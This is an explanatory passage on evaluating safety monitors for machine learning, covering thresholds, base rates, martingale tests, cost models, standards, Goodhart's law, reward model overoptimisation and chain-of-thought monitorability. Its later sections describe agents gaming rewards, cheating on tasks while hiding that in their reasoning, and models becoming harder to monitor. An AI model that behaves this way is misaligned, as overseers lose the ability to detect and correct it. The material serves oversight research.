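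Sometimes the threshold also defines what counts as a failure. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor for language models during finetuning, which can make a model misbehave on subjects far from the training examples. A saved version of the model counts as dangerous if its rate of misaligned answers exceeds a limit. On calibration data, the monitor scored 93.6% on a measure that favours precision when the limit was 5%, and 93.4% when it was 6%. The researchers chose 6% because the monitor then missed fewer dangerous versions. But a version with a rate of 5.5% counts as dangerous only under the 5% limit, so part of the improvement may come from the new definition.

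A threshold can also go out of date. Some networks keep adapting to new data while in use, which can change the scale of their uncertainty scores. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) argues that a fixed threshold is not enough for such networks and recalibrates the threshold continually.

### Threats missing from the calibration data

Calibration data can contain only threats that somebody has foreseen. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much this matters. They built 24 monitors by combining three datasets of small images, two network architectures and four scores, including the maximum softmax probability and the Mahalanobis distance. They tested how well each monitor detected the network's errors under nine threats, three each of novel classes, altered images and adversarial attacks.

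For each of the 216 combinations, they tuned the threshold on four different sets: familiar images alone, and familiar images combined with examples of the threat used in the final test, of the other eight threats, or of all nine.

Dang and colleagues began by maximising F1, but in 116 of 864 experiments the resulting monitor rejected every image in the final test. F1 can be high for such a monitor when errors are common. If 80% of the tuning images are errors, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. Its g-mean is zero because it accepts no correct predictions. They therefore switched to the g-mean, or to F1 on a set in which they had balanced errors and correct predictions by repeating examples from the smaller group.

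Thresholds worked best when the tuning set contained familiar images and the threat the monitor would face. Without examples of that threat, familiar images alone worked better, with the g-mean as the measure. Adding the eight other threats did not help, and once they were in the set, adding the threat the monitor would face made no significant difference. Dang and colleagues suggest that a mixture of unrelated threats spreads out the scores of right and wrong predictions, which moves the threshold away from the best value for any single threat.

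They also tested the common convention of setting the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct predictions. Thresholds tuned with the g-mean did better on measures that balance the two kinds of mistake.

The study compares the strategies by rank, so it shows which did better more consistently but not how many errors a monitor would miss under an unforeseen threat. It still gives a reason to distrust published results for monitors whose developers tuned the threshold on the same kind of shift used in the final test. Engineers should collect examples of likely threats if they can identify them in advance, but otherwise they should probably not add random ones.

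### When errors are rare

Even a well-chosen threshold can produce mostly false alarms, because errors are often much rarer in use than in a test set. Suppose a network is wrong on 2% of 10,000 inputs, and a monitor flags 90% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the correct ones. It flags 180 of the 200 errors and 980 of the 9,800 correct predictions. Only 180 of its 1,160 alarms, or 16%, are real. In general, with an error rate of *p* and a false positive rate FPR, the share of real alarms is

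TPR · *p* / (TPR · *p* + FPR · (1 − *p*)).

Catching every error would raise this share only to 17%. Reducing the false positive rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 65%.

Whether a precision of 16% is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. If each alarm sends a case to a reviewer, the reviewer checks 12% of the cases and sees 90% of the errors. Checking the same number at random would turn up about 23 errors instead of 180. But if each alarm makes a car brake, 980 needless stops would make the system unusable.

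*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring how much a monitor adds to safety, what dangers remain and how much it reduces the system's availability. Dario and colleagues express these as shares of all inputs. In the example, the *safety gain* is 1.8% (errors rejected), the *residual hazard* is 0.2% (errors accepted) and the *availability cost* is 9.8% (correct predictions rejected). Unlike the true positive and true negative rates, these figures take the base rate into account, but they count every error equally unless engineers weight errors by severity. Some errors are less dangerous than others, and the paper gives the example of a car failing to detect a pedestrian who is on the sidewalk.

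### Repeated checks

A test designed for a single batch of data loses its guarantee when engineers repeat it as new data arrive, because every repeated check is another chance for a false alarm.

The sequential tests described earlier avoid this, often by using a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. The wealth in the imaginary bets on the slipping robot is a martingale when the robot slips exactly a quarter of the time. Doob's inequality limits the chance that such a quantity ever grows large.

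Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, used this to detect distribution shift. A small neural network receives one old and one new input in random order and guesses which is newer. If nothing has changed, no network can be right more than half the time on average. After *n* guesses, of which *S* were correct, the monitor computes

*M* = e^*S* / ((1 + e)/2)^*n*.

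A correct guess multiplies *M* by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54. These factors average 1, so without a shift *M* is a martingale. Thirteen correct guesses in a row are enough to bring *M* to 100, at which point the monitor raises an alarm. This threshold limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

They tested the method in a flight simulator, on an aircraft that taxis along a runway using camera images. The monitor learned from morning and afternoon runs, then received one image from each evening run in chronological order. It raised an alarm in all 100 trials, after 14.45 runs on average. An existing martingale method took 161.18 runs on average and missed the shift in 34 trials. Luo and colleagues' modified version of that method, which used features from a trained neural network, took 37.44 runs on average and missed the shift once. In 300 trials without a shift,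 the new monitor raised two false alarms. In a single hardware test, a floating robot had to find a docking target that the researchers gradually covered with white strips. The monitor raised an alarm at attempt 21, and the robot first failed at attempt 30.

The 1% limit applies only when nothing has changed, so it doesn't rule out alarms about harmless changes. A monitor trained on daytime images would raise an alarm every evening, even if the aircraft steered well at dusk. The method can also miss subtle shifts. With these factors, *M* grows in the long run only if the network is correct more than about 62% of the time. At 55%, the monitor would usually never raise an alarm.

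Luo and colleagues designed the method for gradual changes across many runs and say it should not trigger emergency measures within a run. Responding to a sudden obstacle on the runway requires a monitor that evaluates single images.

### Putting a price on each outcome

To decide whether a monitor is worth its false alarms, engineers can assign a cost to every outcome. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues did this for their polyp network by adding costs to the event tree that they use to estimate accuracy:

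| Outcome | Cost per patient |
|---|---|
| The network finds the polyp | $635 |
| Alarm, and the network would have been wrong | $1,905 |
| Alarm, although the network would have been right | $1,955 |
| The network fails and the monitor raises no alarm | $6,735 |

The endoscopy costs $635, and a missed polyp adds a lifetime cost of $6,100. An alarm costs more than a correct detection because the case then goes to a clinician, who may also miss the polyp. A necessary alarm costs $50 less than an unnecessary one because its image is useful for further training. Always asking a clinician costs $1,925, so a system that costs more is not worth using. Most of the figures come from the United States, and Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues intend them mainly as an illustration.

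They then varied the share of images that came from unfamiliar collections. Without a shift detector, the system became more expensive than always asking a clinician once this share exceeded about 0.4. With a detector that called in a clinician after each alarm, the threshold rose to about 0.9. The estimated costs were close to the true costs for the system with the detector. For the system without it, the estimates were much too low at high shift rates, where its failures cost the most.

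The comparison depends heavily on how often clinicians miss polyps. The cost of an unnecessary alarm implies a miss rate of about 22%, since ($1,955 − $635)/$6,100 = 0.216. At that rate, the network is worth using without a monitor as long as it fails on fewer than about 21% of images. If clinicians missed only 10%, always asking a clinician would cost $1,245. The network would then be the worse choice even without a shift in the data, because it fails on 13% of familiar images. The costs also exclude cases where the network marks healthy tissue as a polyp.

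A calculation like this can also guide development. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues estimate that improving the detector's accuracy would save more than an equal improvement in the network's accuracy. They note that the two accuracies may be linked, because a better network can make shifts easier to detect.

### Several monitors at once

An engineer can combine two monitors by raising an alarm when *either* does, which catches more errors, or only when *both* do, which reduces false alarms. How well this works depends on whether the monitors make the same mistakes. The table shows two monitors like the one in the earlier example, each with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, on 10,000 inputs with 200 errors.

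| Alarm if | Mistakes of the two monitors | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either flags the input | Independent | 198 | 1,862 |
| Both flag the input | Independent | 162 | 98 |
| Either or both | Identical | 180 | 980 |

Requiring two monitors to agree removes nine tenths of the false alarms if their mistakes are independent, but none if their mistakes are identical. Engineers can't assume independence, because an unusual image can cause errors in every monitor that relies on the same network.

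Developers can use labelled data to check whether monitors make mistakes independently. In the runway test by Dario and colleagues, if the three monitors' mistakes had been independent, together they would have caught 51% of the network's errors and rejected 40% of its correct predictions. The actual figures were 48% and 39%, so the mistakes were close to independent. This is plausible because the monitors used different information: the aircraft's position, the image's overall appearance and the network's raw scores. Two monitors that both measured distances between encodings would probably overlap much more.

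*ReAP* (2026), a robotics paper, also combines monitors that use different information. One checks what the robot has already done for signs of failure, and the other predicts the consequences of its next action. The combined system raises an alarm if either monitor does. In all four settings, this gave a better combined score for accuracy and timing than either monitor alone.

Dependence also matters when engineers calculate an overall risk. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest a separate event tree for each threat, but warn that this treats the threats as independent. A distribution shift, for example, can cause a fairness violation. The same difficulty arises in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), which combines several monitors' confidence into one probability. Learning how the monitors behave together requires either data from running all of them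 on the same cases or strong assumptions of independence. The paper mentions *copulas*, functions that join separate probability distributions into one, as a way to model the dependence.

Some limits hold without any assumption. If three monitors each have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the chance that at least one of them does is at most 3%. An alarm that goes off when any monitor flags an input never misses more errors than the monitor that misses the fewest.

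Separate alarms can also help engineers choose the right response. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran several martingale monitors on the taxiing aircraft at once. One compared camera images, and another compared the aircraft's deviations from the centreline. A worn camera mainly changes the images, while a new airport also changes the deviations, so the first monitor to raise an alarm indicates the cause. This identified the correct cause in every trial with camera noise or a new airport, and in 89% of trials with a change in brightness, for which they added a third monitor.

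The correct diagnosis made a large difference to the steering network's mean squared error, which was 0.17 before any shift:

| Cause | No action | General retraining | Wrong remedy | Right remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

The right remedy was to replace the camera in the first case and to retrain the network with more weight on recent images in the second. These results come from a simulator with a few known causes. A real aircraft might have several faults at once, or a fault that none of the monitors represents. Hindy and colleagues leave combining correlated monitors to future work.

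### Standards and law

Safety standards also rely on measured quantities where nobody can specify every correct output. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as when a network misreads an unusual scene. As Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains, it requires a numerical *acceptance criterion* for each safety goal. Developers also set *validation targets*, values that they can measure to argue that the system meets the criterion. Burton writes the condition for an acceptably safe system as a probability:

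*P*(*G* holds | *A* holds) ≥ AC

*A* stands for assumptions about operating conditions, *G* for what the system guarantees under them, and AC for the acceptance criterion. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to serve as *G*, because developers have to state from what distance the system must detect pedestrians, how much of a pedestrian may be hidden, and how many misclassifications in a row are tolerable.

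Nobody knows exactly how often each situation occurs on the road, so developers use the failure rate in tests as a proxy for the true probability. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets a strict criterion, such as failing less than once in 10,000 cases, they would need about 30,000 representative test cases without a failure. Burton therefore recommends combining test results with other evidence, including how well the system's runtime measures stop the network's errors from causing harm.

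UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, extends this kind of measurement to products in operation. Developers write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, and attach *safety performance indicators* to its claims, each combining a measurement with a threshold. For example, a developer might claim that a car detects pedestrians early enough, and count late detections per 1,000 kilometres. If the count exceeds the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if the car has not hit anybody.

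The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the operational design domain in its guidance for machine learning. Its 2024 definition of the domain, which Dario and colleagues quote, includes limits on place, time of day and environment. A monitor can check only the limits for which it has data. The runway images came with the aircraft's position and orientation but no information about weather or lighting, so the monitor could not check the requirement for clear daylight. Even when only position and orientation were checked, just 64% of the images in the original training set lay inside the domain, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training.

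The EU AI Act applies to many more kinds of product. Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, providers will have to test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined in advance. They will also have to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use. After the sale, they will have to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, which the Act calls *post-market monitoring*.

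The Act does not set a general minimum for accuracy, so providers still have to justify their thresholds. They will also need labels for a sample of cases to check whether the declared accuracy holds in use.

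## When a surrogate becomes a target

Once a provider has declared an accuracy figure, its developers have a reason to adjust the system until it meets that figure. The same can happen with a surrogate: developers can train a network to score well on it, tune the network's settings or instructions, or build several versions and keep the one with the best score. The tests described so far mostly measured how well a surrogate tracks failures when nobody is trying to improve the score, and that relation can change once developers start trying.

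This is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Four ways the relation can break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms, which often occur together.

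In the *regressional* form, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. If a hospital tries 20 networks and keeps the one with the highest estimated accuracy, that estimate is probably too high, because a network is more likely to rank first if its accuracy was overestimated.

In the *extremal* form, optimisation pushes the score to values at which nobody has observed the relation. Among ordinary polyp networks, those with small encoding distances may make few errors. But if developers train a network to make the distance as small as possible, it may give every image the same encoding. All the distances are then zero, and the network can't tell a polyp from healthy tissue. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this form harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

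The *causal* form arises when someone changes the score but not what linked it to the goal. Dark frames may coincide with missed polyps because dirt on the lens causes both. Brightening the frames with software improves the score but leaves the dirt on the lens. Similarly, the heart drugs in the CAST trial suppressed irregular beats without preventing deaths.

The *adversarial* form involves someone with different aims. Suppose a hospital pays its supplier a bonus for a low alarm rate, and the monitor raises an alarm when the maximum softmax probability is low. The supplier can reduce alarms by doubling the network's raw scores, which raises its confidence without changing its answers. For raw scores of 2 and 0, the confidence rises from 0.88 to 0.98.

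### Half the promised quality

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Let a system's score be *S* = *Q* + *E*, where *Q* is its true quality and *E* is an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero. The average quality of systems with a score of *s* is then

E[*Q* | *S* = *s*] = *s* · Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*E*)).

If the two variances are equal, this is *s*/2, so a system chosen for its high score has, on average, a true quality of half that score. For example, if both variances are 1 and an engineer picks the highest-scoring of ten systems, the winning score averages about 2.18 and the winner's true quality about 1.09. Picking by true quality instead would give an average of 1.54.

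Choosing by score is still much better than choosing at random, which would give an average true quality of zero. The engineer can also correct the estimate by halving it, if the variances are known. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that true quality always rises with the score in this model, so a fall in quality must have another cause.

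One reason a surrogate may fail as a target is that its error is usually small but occasionally very large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome of optimising the measure depends on how common such extreme errors are. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, and *strong* if it is harmful.

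*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one question. Two are common, each with a probability of 0.49. Their true acceptability is 0.9 and 0.6, and their scores are 0.62 and 0.48, so the score ranks them correctly. The third has a probability of only 0.02 and an acceptability of 0.4, but a misleading feature gives it the highest score, 0.64. If a program generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the averages are:

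| Answers generated | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | **0.84** |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | **0.64** | 0.47 |

With four answers, the bad kind rarely appears, and the score mostly helps to choose between the other two kinds. With 100 answers, the bad kind appears 87% of the time and always gets the highest score when it does. An engineer who tested the score on a few ordinary answers might never see the problem.

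### Experiments with reward models

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. A *reward model* is a network trained on human comparisons of answers to score new answers by how much people would prefer them. The score is a surrogate for human judgement. In *reinforcement learning*, the reward model scores a language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Best-of-n* sampling leaves the language model unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of the *n* answers it generates.

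Gao and colleagues measured true quality with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, because using people would have taken a very large number of judgements. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the comparisons. They then optimised language models against a smaller reward model and measured the result with the gold one.

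They plotted true quality against the distance *d* from the starting model, defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*d*² = E[log(*π*(*s*) / *π*₀(*s*))]

Here *π*(*s*) and *π*₀(*s*) are the probabilities of answer *s* after and before optimisation, and the average is over answers from the optimised model. For best-of-*n*, *d*² is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

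True quality first rose and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the curves, with constants *α* for the early benefit and *β* for the later damage. The peaks follow from setting the slope to zero:

| Method | True quality | Peak at *d* = | Back to the starting level at *d* = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | *d*(*α* − *βd*) | *α*/(2*β*) | *α*/*β* |
| Reinforcement learning | *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) | e^(*α*/*β* − 1) | e^(*α*/*β*) |

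With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, for example, best-of-*n* would peak at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, so it is more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so they allowed more optimisation before the peak. A larger language model did not over-optimise more, although the experiments covered only two sizes.

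Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved but didn't improve the quality reached at any given distance. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that such limits can't distinguish reward gained from better outputs from reward gained by exploiting the reward model's errors.

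One weakness of the study is that the gold model had the same basic design as the small reward models, so their errors may have been more alike than those of a reward model and a person. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### What later work has changed

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits models trained directly on preferences. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape. The effect of the amount of training data is also unresolved. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues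 varied the amount but found no explicit law.

Even the shape varies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting on it does no damage. It cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among generated answers, in which true quality can also improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. An engineer therefore can't assume that a moderate amount of optimisation is safe.

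The same paper describes damage from tuning a prompt without training the network. After a change to the prompt, a measure of how well a model's explanations matched the reference explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the model copied the references' vocabulary. The model became no more precise at identifying defects.

An exact check doesn't have this problem as long as it covers the whole requirement. In an experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), selecting answers with a learned checker improved true quality up to about 512 candidates, but quality had fallen to 0.10 by 2,048. With a check that executed the answers, quality kept rising and reached 0.83. For most of the requirements in earlier sections, nobody can write an exact check.

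### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A second model can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to rewrite a test instead of repairing the program. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes such monitoring as promising but imperfect and warns that it may be fragile. *Monitorability* here means how well a monitor can identify what a model is doing, including whether it will cause harm.

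Suppose an agent cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and its reasoning mentions the cheating in 80 of them. The monitor flags those 80. Developers now subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The agent can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by not mentioning the cheating, and the penalty is the same for both:

| | Before training | Agent stops cheating | Agent stops mentioning it |
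|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with cheating | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Alarms | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 80% | 80% | 4% |

The last two columns have the same number of alarms, so the developers can't use the monitor to tell which of the two outcomes they have. If cheating earns reward on the tasks, training may well favour the outcome in the last column, because the agent then keeps that reward. Training on a surrogate can therefore remove the information that made it useful.

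Written reasoning can also become less informative without such training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI based its concern about evasion largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. But the standard monitorability tests also showed a decrease, according to the system card as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

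OpenAI adds that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. If those flags depend partly on what a model's reasoning reveals, the lower count is hard to interpret, because a model whose reasoning reveals less would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

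A related measure, *controllability*, is how often a model can change its reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding a certain word. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported in March 2026 that most models scored below 10%. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reported that by September, Astra had reached 60.9% on reasoning of about 1,000 tokens. The earlier models GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 1.7% and 16.1%. High controllability makes a model's reasoning weaker evidence, though it doesn't prove that the model hides anything.

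OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes let models solve more problems without written reasoning. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. The March study had found the opposite for one kind of reinforcement learning, so the effect probably depends on the details. Both quantities are surrogates for monitorability that OpenAI calls imperfect, but it expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

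### Keeping the surrogate out of training

The obvious remedy is to keep the surrogate out of training. For written reasoning, developers must withhold the chain of thought from the automated graders, which are usually language models that judge the answers. Developers lose a training signal that might have reduced misbehaviour, but the monitor's readings stay more informative.

Companies have found it difficult to reliably keep chains of thought out of the reward function's view. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function and affected three of Anthropic's models before anyone noticed. OpenAI made a similar mistake and discovered it with a system built to detect such training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating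 the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs in question.

OpenAI found no measurable effect on the grader's rewards or on its monitorability score. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly accepts this in its review but describes a case that the tests could miss. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions an undesirable goal in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader lowers the reward only in those runs. They would make up 15 runs in a million (the review gives 150, apparently an arithmetic error). With enough training, the model might learn to leave out the goal while its score on the standard tests stayed the same. Redwood estimates a chance of about 3% that the training suppressed such evidence.

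Monitoring a model's reasoning can become less reliable even if graders never see that reasoning. Redwood Research notes that rewarding a model's answers can also change its reasoning, and that a new model can inherit uninformative reasoning from older models whose text it learned from. Developers also optimise for the monitor if they keep changing the training until the monitor stops raising alarms. Choosing the best of ten versions applies much weaker pressure than reinforcement learning, but it still favours versions that the monitor misjudges.

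Architecture can also affect how readable a model's reasoning is. Astra passes its internal values through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would extend this technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard. Inc. Russia, describing earlier research by OpenAI, reports that a smaller model with long reasoning is easier to monitor than a larger one with short reasoning and can sometimes match its performance, but needs more computing power.

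### Holding other measures in reserve

Developers can also keep a second measure that they never use for training or selection. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends checking a trained model against held-out human judgements, along with safety tests and adversarial prompts. The experiments by Gao and colleagues are good evidence that this can work, because the gold model showed a decline that the small reward model's score did not.

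A reserve measure has to make different mistakes from the measure it checks. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons may give high scores to the same overlong answers. A reserve measure also loses its independence with use. A developer who tests 20 versions on it and releases the one with the best score has turned it into another target. Fresh human judgements avoid this but cost money every time.

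OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company combines several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others may still work. OpenAI monitors its models' actions as well as their reasoning, and restricts what the models can access. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

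### Renewing the labels

If a model has moved away from the answers that the reward model learned to judge, developers can collect new labels on its current answers and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If developers cover a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, true quality becomes

*d*(*α* − *β* log *d* + *β* log *k*).

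The gain from *k* rounds over a single round is *βd* log *k*. At a fixed distance, going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four, so each further gain of the same size takes more labelling. In these experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. If every round needed 2,000 new comparisons, ten rounds would need 20,000.

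This is a calculation, not an experiment, and it assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same in every round. Taken literally, the formula implies that ten rounds would multiply the highest achievable quality by ten, and such growth can't continue indefinitely. Gao and colleagues accept that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds. They also note that new labels don't remove the regressional part of the problem, because the new reward model has its own random errors.

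New labels help a monitor that reads a model's reasoning if the signs of misbehaviour have changed but are still in the text. If the reasoning no longer contains anything that distinguishes cheating from honest work, relabelling cannot make the monitor able to check the requirement. Engineers then have to monitor something else, such as the model's actions or the values it computes internally.
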